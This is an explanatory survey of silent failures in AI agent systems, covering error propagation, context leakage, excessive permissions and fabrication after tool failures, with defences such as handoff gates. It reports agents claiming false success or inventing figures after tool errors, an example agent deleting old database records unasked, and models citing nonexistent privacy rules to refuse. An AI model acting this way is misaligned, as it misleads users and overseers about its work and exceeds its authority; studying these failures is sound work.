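# Silent Failures in AI Agent Systems: Error Propagation, Context Leakage and Excessive Permissions

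## How agent systems work and what makes a failure silent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. A tool is any function the program makes available, such as searching the web, running a shell command, querying a database or sending an email. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, research questions and do routine office work. Several agents often split one task, and they often use real accounts and passwords.

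A silent failure in an agent system gives no error signal that a person or monitor can act on when it happens. It can arise because later steps accept a wrong intermediate result, because material enters or leaves an agent's working text when it should not, or because an agent has more permissions than its task needs. These failures can happen without an attacker, though attackers can exploit the same weaknesses.

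### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same pattern:

1. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call.
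3. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message without asking for a tool.

A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. The length of this text is limited, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls while working on one request. When the context grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version. Any detail left out of the shorter version no longer influences the model.

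The loop ends when the model writes something like "I added the file you asked for". Nothing in the loop checks that claim against the files on disk.

When a tool fails, the harness appends the error text to the context like any other result, and the model has to choose a response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three cases. If a data service is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, the agent should change the call. If a service refuses access because a token is missing, the agent should stop and tell the user. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the response to each case in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses it during the run and may choose differently next time.

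### Several agents on one task

Suppose a company wants a monthly sales report and sets up four agents to produce and send it. The gatherer queries the order database. The analyst computes totals and changes from the month before. The writer drafts the report, and the mailer sends it to a list of recipients. A small scheduling program starts each agent in turn and gives it its task.

That program is an orchestrator, which is any agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts. An agent that receives a part is a sub-agent. In a handoff, one agent passes output or a task to another, usually as plain text.

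The orchestrator can itself be an agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a research job, creates sub-agents to search in parallel and combines their findings. The results depend heavily on how the lead agent words each assignment. When it gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

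Agent systems differ in how much text one agent passes to another. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a design that passes little. A sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context. The parent gives it only a written prompt and gets back only its final message. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a design that passes much more, in which the next agent takes over the conversation and sees its entire history unless the developer filters it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an option between these two, in which a main agent calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the final answer.

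Narrow and wide handoffs each have a drawback for the sales team. With narrow handoffs, the analyst receives the gatherer's table but not the record of how the query ran, so the analyst misses any warning the gatherer left out of its final message. With wide handoffs, the analyst can see the warning, but the mailer can also see everything the gatherer read.

Agents also share information through storage that outlasts any one context. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to memory because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, members of an agent team message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list. The sales team has a shared folder of notes and earlier reports.

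Finally, agents need credentials. The gatherer logs in to the database, and the mailer holds a key to the company's mail account. An agent's authority is everything its tools and credentials allow it to do, whatever its instructions say. Telling the gatherer only to read does not reduce its authority if its login also allows it to delete data.

It is easy to give an agent broad permissions by accident. In Anthropic's toolkit, a sub-agent whose definition lists no tools inherits every tool available to sub-agents. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

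The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this rule is harder to apply to agents. A phone app's developer can set its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, but an agent's job depends on what the user types. For example, an agent needs write access to one comment box to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, but it needs no write access to summarise the same issue.

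### Three failures in the sales team

Sales rise from 500,000 euros in March to 540,000 in April. But the query tool returns at most 1,000 rows, and April has more orders than that, so the returned rows add up to only 410,000 euros. The analyst correctly calculates an 18% fall from the incomplete table, the writer explains the supposed decline, and the mailer sends the report. This is error propagation, in which later steps accept a wrong intermediate result and build on it.

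In May the figures are right, but the order table has a notes column where a clerk has recorded in confidence that a large customer is close to insolvency. The gatherer passes the column to the writer, which uses the note to explain a dip in one region, and the report goes to a mailing list that includes an outside distributor. This is context leakage, in which information reaches an agent, user or tool that is not authorised to have it. Its counterpart is context contamination, in which wrong, stale or foreign material enters an agent's context and changes what the agent does. For example, the writer might find last year's report in the shared folder and copy a sales target that no longer applies.

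In June the report arrives on time, with the right figures, and goes to the right people. But while preparing it, the gatherer deletes all orders more than two years old to speed up a slow query. Nobody asked for this, but the database carries out the command because the company gave the gatherer a login meant for its engineers.

Every agent reports success in all three months, but each fault takes a different check to find. April's report is wrong, and comparing it with the full database would show the error. May's report is true, so fact-checking would not reveal the fault; someone has to compare the report's contents with what each recipient is allowed to know. In June, the access controls worked as the company had configured them. The fault began when the gatherer received the engineers' login, before it deleted anything, and an audit of the login's permissions could have found it.

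Security researchers make a similar distinction. Christodorescu and colleagues treat least privilege and secure information flow as separate principles. For each of 11 real attacks, they record which of the two it violated. One attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, used prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. They mark this attack as violating secure information flow but not least privilege. A leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin violated both.

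The families can overlap. Restricting the mailer to company addresses would have kept May's note from the distributor, but no restriction on the mailer would have corrected April's total.

### Silent failure and crash

A crash is the opposite of a silent failure because the program stops and displays an error. Ordinary software often raises an exception, an error that halts normal execution, when its input is malformed. This keeps the bad value from spreading and shows where the problem began. A language model has no such built-in stop. It continues whatever text it receives, so half a table or an empty search result can produce a paragraph as fluent as one based on sound data.

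Ordinary programs can also hide errors, and models often notice that something is wrong, so the difference is one of degree. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice faults. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, in settings such as travel booking and a file system, while test software introduced at most one fault per run. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, the rate was 58.8%. Even that rate overstates how well the agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong. Prompting the agent to check each result made no measurable difference in the two models Kraishan tried it on. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not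 hold for newer ones.

Bug reports from real use show the same weakness. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined user-filed issues from four open-source agent projects and identified 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 cases. Another 71 were crashes, and the rest were raw error messages in place of an answer, endless retries and hangs. In one silent case, Codex compacted a long session, and the shortened history left out the files it had already edited. Codex then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. In another, Codex described in detail how it had tested a web page in a browser, but the harness had no record of any such tool calls.

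These counts include only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably understate the number of silent ones. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite, reports that about three quarters of failures in multi-agent systems are silent.

The harness strongly affects whether a failure is loud. In Chen and colleagues' data, 37 of the 47 bugs in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, were crashes, largely because its code raises an exception when the model's output does not fit the expected format. In Codex, only 2 of 82 bugs were crashes, and 56 were silent. The projects differ in other ways too, but developers can evidently make some of these failures loud without changing the model.

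### Gray failure

Engineers of large computer systems faced a version of this problem before there were agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In most of the serious incidents, a component kept running badly while the monitor continued to report it as healthy. Designers of fault-tolerant systems had commonly assumed that a component either works or stops, so that a monitor can detect the stop and restart or replace the component.

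A simple case is a server with one module that handles requests and another that sends out a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the server is alive. If the request module gets stuck while the heartbeat continues, customers get no service and the monitor sees no fault. Huang and colleagues call this gap differential observability: one party suffers from a failure that another party, the one responsible for detecting and repairing it, does not perceive. They define gray failure as the situation in which at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. Their model has four cases:

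| | User sees no problem | User sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor sees no problem** | Working normally, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **Monitor sees a problem** | Early warning, time to repair | Crash or other open failure |

A typical monitor for the sales team would check whether each agent ran, whether its tool calls returned and whether the email went out. In April, all of these checks pass. If a regional manager knows that sales were good and complains about the report, the case meets the definition of gray failure.

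But if the manager believes the report, neither the user nor the monitor sees a problem, and the case falls in the top left cell of the table, alongside systems that work. Agents differ here from the older model, in which a customer of a stuck server knows that no answer came. Readers of a fluent report have to know the subject to suspect anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for the extreme form, in which the model turns an error into convincing content.

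A failure seems much less likely to be silent when someone can independently check the system's actual state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 recorded customer-service runs in which a program checked the final state of the environment. Advani counted cases of false success, where the agent tells the customer that something, such as a refund, is done when the records show it is not. These cases made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

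## How an error signal is lost before anyone sees it

A failure can be silent even when part of the system recorded an error. The record may sit in a log that nobody reads, reach the user without its explanation, or enter a model's context as if it were data. Wu traces how this happened in 22 incidents between April and June 2026, all in a personal assistant that Wu runs.

The assistant runs on one Mac and exchanges messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, including a nightly search for themes in the owner's notes and an evening digest. Wu checks it with 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the code and configuration with written rules. Wu included an incident in the study if the system had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green, and if Wu had finished a full analysis of its causes.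 In the 22 incidents, Wu counted at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed but never reached a person in a form they could act on.

### Five ways to lose an error signal

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

| Mechanism | Incidents | One case |
|---|---|---|
| The code is right, but the machine it runs on behaves differently from the developer's | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and took the monitoring script down with it for 7 days |
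| The code relies on a format or file layout that real use does not follow | 4 | A program misread a model's output after the model left out one line |
| A layer of software drops the error or strips out its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "Bad Gateway" |
| A model turns an error or other stray text into a confident false statement | 4 | A digest described a crisis that had not happened |
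| Someone skips a step in operating the system, or a diagnostic tool gives false reassurance | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody added it to the Mac's scheduler |

The misread output shows how thousands of tests can pass while the product is wrong. The program expected a fixed number of lines per item and identified each field by its position. When the model skipped a line, every later field moved up by one, and the assistant sent messages with a separator string where the title should have been. Tests catch this error only if their author thinks to check what happens when a line is missing. In a later incident, 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the real program never produces.

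Wu had written, tested and registered the job that never ran. The failure was hard to notice because a job that never starts writes no log, so there was no error for a scanner to find.

### Two errors, step by step

For two days in a row, the evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic code for a server that got a bad answer from another server. The system had stopped calling its main model provider and switched to a backup, and the daytime jobs had then used up the backup's free quota. The backup provider's reply stated this, but the explanation disappeared over three hops:

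1. The adapter, which connects the assistant to its model providers, wrapped the reply in a 502 error.
2. The proxy, the next program in line, turned the error into a short string without reading the body of the response.
3. The client that ran the digest kept only the code number and its standard phrase.

Each program did something reasonable, and the owner received an alert, but it contained nothing about a quota. Wu calls this dilution and distinguishes it from swallowing, in which no alert arrives. In one example of swallowing, the function that summarised the governance checks counted only those with the status "fail". Checks that had crashed had the status "error", so the function left them out and reported that all the rules held.

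One malformed character led to the digest about a crisis. A nightly job has a model pick out points of interest from about 290 notes, then has a model look for themes that connect them.

1. Some text from the web contained half of a two-part Unicode character. The code that writes requests for the model crashed on it and left the request cut short.
2. The adapter rejected the incomplete request with HTTP 400, the code for a malformed request.
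3. A logging function printed this error to standard output, the channel on which a program normally returns its results. The script that had called it collected everything on that channel and stored it as the points of interest.
4. The model in the last stage received a file full of lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", with instructions to find themes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
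5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

No test failed at any point, and the result looked like every other digest. This is the kind of failure that Wu calls "fail-plausible".

Material other than error messages can also have this effect. A model writing a digest received a list of the day's papers relevant to the owner's project, wrongly inferred that the project had been released, and announced the release. The papers were real, but the context didn't include the reason they were listed. Ordinary code can also produce a fabrication. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a simple script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that the call had succeeded.

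### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the cause of nearly every incident into a trigger that starts the fault, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that keeps people from noticing. In the Hugging Face case, the malformed character was the trigger and the logging function that mixed errors with data was the amplifier. The fault stayed hidden because nothing checked the stored file's contents.

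Removing the bad character would have fixed that night's run, but text from the web will always contain other oddities, and any error the function printed could have reached the model the same way. A system's owner can't remove every trigger, but can change the limited number of places where the system spreads or hides errors. Wu's most effective fix was three characters long and sent the log messages to standard error, a separate channel for diagnostics.

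Repairing only the immediate trigger of a failure can let it recur. Wu fixed a missing import statement in one script. Two days later, an automated tool inserted a validation step with the same omission into eight scripts. The step failed in all eight, but a guard meant to keep jobs running caught the errors and skipped the step, and every test passed.

Wu reports that every recurrence followed a narrow repair of this kind. After Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole code base, the same fault did not return. The study covers only eight weeks, though, so some scans had little time to fail.

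### How long the failures lasted and who found them

The silent periods ranged from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour failure began when the agent noted that it had finished a task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the software running the agent reserves for a control file. If the file contains any text, the model is instructed to answer with a short acknowledgement code when nothing needs attention, and another program strips that code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the owner got an empty reply to every message.

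The 60-day failure affected backups to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. By default, macOS denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk. The same restriction had blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate. They returned empty output, just as they would have if there had been nothing to find, and the system recorded it as normal.

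A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, often from a vague sense that a digest looked shallow or that a message had not come. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output without coding. This share may be lower for other systems, since few have an owner who reads the output so attentively.

Wu also checked whether the governance audit, as it stood at the time, could have prevented each of the first 15 incidents. It could not have fully prevented any of them, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the fault concerned something no check had ever covered. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. Wu concludes that this kind of audit is good at stopping old faults from returning but poor at predicting new ones.

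Any fault that the tests or the audit caught in time would not have become a silent incident, so the study could not count it. The zero therefore does not measure how many faults the audit prevents overall. The study also omits failures that are still silent, so the longest silence may exceed 60 days.

The study also covers only one system on one operating system, and no independent annotators checked how Wu classified the incidents. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build the assistant, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the code and the incident reports, so others can check the counts, but the explanations of what caused the incidents rest largely on Wu and Claude's own judgement. The mechanisms are easier to trust than the percentages because a reader can trace each one through the code.

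### Defences that keep the signal intact

Several of Wu's defences follow directly from the incidents. A scan of the whole code base now checks for diagnostic messages on channels meant for data. A rule requires each layer to pass on the original cause of an error, which would have shown the owner the word "quota". Diagnostic tools now record "access denied" separately from "empty".

Wu also labels each source with one of five credibility grades before a model reads it, and the proxy removes system alerts from the chat history. Wu added the removal after an alert stayed in the history as an ordinary message and the model, thirty-six minutes later, answered an unrelated question from the owner with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings.

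The last layer of defence is prompts that tell the model not to invent information. In one job, they reduced the targeted kinds of false statement by 53 to 92%. Wu considers them insufficient on their own, because a prompt cannot remove an error message that is already in the data.

Checks can also fail silently, so Wu tests each new one by deliberately introducing the fault it should catch, confirming that the check reports it, and then undoing the change. In one such test, the check passed even though Wu had deliberately broken the rule. The program that ran the checks had been looking for their code in the wrong field of a configuration file. For months, it had found no code there for 67 of the checks, run an empty command for each, and recorded a pass.

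### How agents handle failed and empty results

Wu's incidents show that a model can turn an error into a false report, but they all come from a single assistant, so they cannot show how often agents do this. Several experiments in 2026 measured the frequency by making tools fail on purpose. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, gives a useful standard for judging the results. If a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the agent should report the failure and that it cannot finish, or clearly label the parts of its output that it could not verify.

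Whether agents report a tool failure honestly depends heavily on how the tool fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts available only through a tool, such as the balance of a fictional account, and made every call return without a usable value. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model always reported the failure honestly under their standard working prompt. When the tool returned the status "ok" with a redaction mark in place of the value, the model gave a false answer or a false excuse in 45.3% of cases. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 8.1% for empty results. These figures include answers that repeated the unusable text as if it were the balance, which a user might notice.

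Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents longer tasks with real files and databases, and scheduled a fault in each of 2,100 runs. The agents gave a confident wrong answer in 17.3% of runs. The rate was 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file, and 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. The sales team's April report contained the same error.

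To test whether the content a tool returned affected how often agents fabricated answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only the reply. The agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit denial.

Agents that retried a failing call more often were less likely to invent an answer. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. When the data came back partial or garbled, agents repeated the call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it.

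Incomplete data affected agents differently in the two experiments, probably because of what remained after the reply was cut. Cut-off replies caused the most trouble for Kaynar and colleagues' agents, whose tools could return complete rows from which an agent could calculate a plausible total. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the requested value, which left a visible gap. This led to a false answer or excuse in only 3.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any failure marked "ok".

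Empty results are harder to score, because "no records" is sometimes the right answer. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models empty, null, malformed or partial results marked as successful, and classed 56.6% of the valid responses as fabrications. But these include responses telling the user that no data was available for an account. Many people would accept that as a fair reading of an empty list, so the figure probably overstates how often the models made something up.

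Singh also found that safety instructions can lead a model to invent a policy or similar restriction to explain missing data. This happened in 1 of 396 responses with a neutral prompt, and in 15 of 380 after Singh added a standard sentence about protecting privacy and security. For example, when asked for a patient's allergy history, one model refused, citing privacy protocols that did not exist. The numbers are small and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old, but this failure would be especially hard to spot because an operator who saw the refusal would think the system was working as intended.

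### Instructions, warnings and enforcement

Developers often don't tell agents what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine widely used agent toolkits and found no such instructions in any of them. They then listed what counts as a failure and required the model to begin its answer by declaring the retrieval either OK or FAILED. False answers and excuses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Since every call in their benchmark failed, the test could not show how often this requirement would make a model reject good data.

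A more general instruction helped less. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It did not fall with partial data, where it went from 38% to 40%, because an agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed. A supervising model that checked the agents' answers against what their tools had returned reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% with partial data, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

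The false success that Advani found among customer-service agents also appeared in a second set of runs. In these, older coding agents worked in simulated personal apps and then recorded success or failure in a database. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs for which they recorded an outcome.

Some faults leave no trace in the reply. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken requests to each of 15 public research services, such as databases of scientific papers and proteins. Eleven of the 15 accepted at least one request, returned the code for success and gave a wrong or incomplete result. Most often the service ignored a misspelled filter and counted everything, which in the worst case inflated the count 691-fold.

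An extra query can expose such a fault. Suppose an agent asks how many April orders came from Germany. That number plus the number of April orders from elsewhere must equal all April orders. If the service ignores the country, both parts equal the full total, and their sum is twice what it should be. More generally, for a set of conditions *A* and a further condition *C*, a correct service must satisfy

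N(*A* and *C*) + N(*A* and not *C*) = N(*A*),

where N is the number of matching records. Dip and colleagues had the harness run this test automatically, and compared ways of using the result in seven openly available models:

| What happens when a result fails the test | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The harness warns the agent, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
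| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% |

The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound results to 0.43 after a warning, and many mentioned the problem, but they usually gave the number anyway. Allowing them to leave the question open greatly reduced wrong answers on average, although the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the number kept the rate below 4% for every model.

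With a faulty service, however, the agents whose harness withheld numbers mostly answered that they could not determine the count, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The test also misses faults that preserve the equation. On six new kinds of fault, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Dip and colleagues also let the harness recalculate the count another way. This produced more correct answers, but on the new faults the harness marked 49 wrong counts as verified.

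Prevention worked much better when the mistake was a misspelled filter in a real service's documentation. Before sending each request, the harness checked its parameter names against the service's published list and rejected unknown ones. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

More capable models did not solve the problem by themselves. Without a guard, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, the highest rate of the ten models Dip and colleagues tested. Warnings reduced its rate to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models stayed above 50% even with warnings.

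Newer models seem to misreport their own work less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares models in the same training environments and counts the episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicts what it did. The rate was 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. But an agent that passes on a wrong count from a tool has reported its own actions accurately, so this measure would not count that error.

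## How a wrong result travels down a chain of agents

When an agent passes on a wrong count, the next agent starts from the wrong number. How often this makes the final result wrong depends on how many steps the chain has and whether a later step can correct the error.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and no later step corrects an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, a 50-step task succeeds about 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95.1% of the time.

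If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of success for the whole task falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy let models complete much longer tasks. The paper states that the formula assumes every step has the same independent chance of success and the model never corrects itself, but neither assumption holds in practice.

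Agents' errors tend to come in streaks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents using Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents working in a computer terminal, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

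Because errors come in streaks, an error-free run is more likely than the average error rate suggests. At the software rates, about 4.8% of the steps in a long run would be wrong. The software tasks averaged 28 steps, and putting the 4.8% average into the formula gives a run of that length a 25% chance of having no errors. The actual chance at these rates is the chance that a streak never starts, which is 0.97²⁸, or 43%.

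Steps also differ in difficulty. If 49 steps of a 50-step task always succeed and one fails half the time, the average reliability is 99% per step, but the task succeeds only 50% of the time. Only making the unreliable step more reliable would raise that rate.

Agents repair some errors. Rahman and colleagues' agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The formula also describes only a straight chain, and errors spread differently when agents can send work back to one another.

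### A false figure in a four-agent pipeline

The formula treats an error as either present or absent, but an error can also change form as agents work on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a financial pipeline much like the sales team. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each later agent sees only the text from the agent before it, so it cannot look at the filings.

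Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions about real companies. A program planted 346 false figures in the researcher agent's output, two or three per question. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

They illustrate the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was 63.1 billion dollars. (The shift in this example is 12.8%, slightly smaller than those in the experiment.)

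1. The researcher's output gives the cost as 71.2 billion.
2. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase on the previous year.
3. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions.
4. The reviewer approves the report as a well-structured analysis with sound reasoning.

The report still contains the false figure, and now also a percentage and a cause that agree with it. If the analyst had the right figure for the previous year, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%, so the writer has explained an increase that didn't happen.

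Singh and Pawar used two methods to check the text after each agent. A GPT-4o judge with no access to the filings looked for suspicious claims, and a program compared the numbers with the correct values. The table shows the share of the 346 false figures that each method detected.

| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Comparison with correct values | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
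| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest drop comes when the analyst turns the figures into calculations. The reviewer makes little difference. In the final report, both methods missed 82 of the 346 figures.

Part of the decline probably has a harmless cause. The writer leaves out some figures, which checkers then cannot detect, but these rates still count all 346. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, only 65.9% of the planted figures remained in the text after the writer finished.

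A stronger judge catches more errors but still misses some. Of four other models that examined the researcher's output, the best, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0% of the false figures. It caught 98.0% of the false percentages, which were often obviously implausible, but only 85.6% of the false dollar amounts. Without the filing, there is little basis for choosing 63.1 billion over 71.2 billion. Singh and Pawar project, but did not measure, that this model's detection rate would fall to between 60 and 65% by the final report.

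The agents in this experiment ran on GPT-4o mini, and those in the later experiment ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models were old by 2026. Newer agents might question a strange figure more often, but they would still have no filing to check it against.

### Multiplying the escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar model the process as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A false figure starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived value, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. To estimate how often a figure escapes at each stage, they used boundary gates, which check an agent's output at the handoff before the next agent uses it. The first gate missed 24.6% of the false figures, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. The model therefore predicts that

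0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

of false figures will survive. The measured share was 16.2%.

Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to gates that failed to recognise a number after an agent had rounded it or changed its format or units. Their results also suggest that they calculated each rate over all 346 figures, which is a more basic problem because multiplying the rates is valid only if each one applies to the figures that escaped the earlier gates.

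The gates also tended to miss the same figures. The first gate alone caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. All three gates therefore missed 23.1%, more than twice the predicted share. Fewer than 23.1% survived, presumably because agents happened to drop some of the figures the gates had missed.

The 89.3% also overstates how often a false figure in prose goes undetected. The third gate caught 10.7% of the 346 planted figures, but only about a quarter of them were still in the text when it ran, so it caught roughly two-fifths of the figures it could have caught.

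### Where to put the check

Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline:

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the comparison favours the gates, because they could send corrections to the next agent, while the end check could only flag errors. Since the end check could not change the report, the small difference between the first two columns is probably due to chance.

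An end check that could block a report or send it back might do much better. In the first experiment, comparing the final report with the correct values still exposed 67.1% of the false figures. An early gate would keep one advantage, since it stops the error before other agents do work they would have to repeat.

Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first gate before the others because it caught nearly every figure that any gate caught. But they never ran a pipeline with the first gate alone, and the later gates seem to have helped remove figures it had already caught. Agents often failed to apply the first gate's correction, so 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the analyst's output. The second gate flagged many of them again, and only 24.6% remained after the writer. Without gates, the share fell only from 92.2% after the analyst to 65.9% after the writer.

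In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a false figure, the next agent removed the figure without inserting the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The gates raised only one false alarm. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value into the next agent's context, rather than attaching a note and relying on the agent to follow it.

The quality score is a poor guide. It measured only whether a report was internally consistent, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. It also seems noisy, because it rose from 4.16 to 4.44 when the end check was added, even though the check didn't change the reports.

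A bigger limitation is that the gates had access to the correct values, which are unavailable in many real tasks. A company that already knew its April sales would not need agents to add them up. A gate can sometimes use weaker evidence instead. For the sales team, a program between the gatherer and the analyst could count April's orders in the database and stop the run if the gatherer's table has fewer rows. The test Dip and colleagues built for faulty counts also works without the correct answer.

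Small errors could pass too. The gates ignored differences of up to 2%, and Singh and Pawar did not test shifts below 5%. They also advise checking a result before an agent saves it to shared memory, where later agents could pick up any error.

### When later agents reduce an error

In some chains, later agents make errors smaller. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, using reference facts and a model judge. The average score *h* runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. They then calculated an amplification factor for each chain:

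*A* = *h*(last agent) / *h*(first agent)

A value above 1 means errors grew along the chain, and a value below 1 means they shrank. The score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains, a factor of 0.84, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains, a factor of 0.64.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them and made another 19.4% less wrong. It kept the error in 21.3% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%. It deleted 11.4% of the claims, and in 3.8% of cases it spoiled or removed a true claim.

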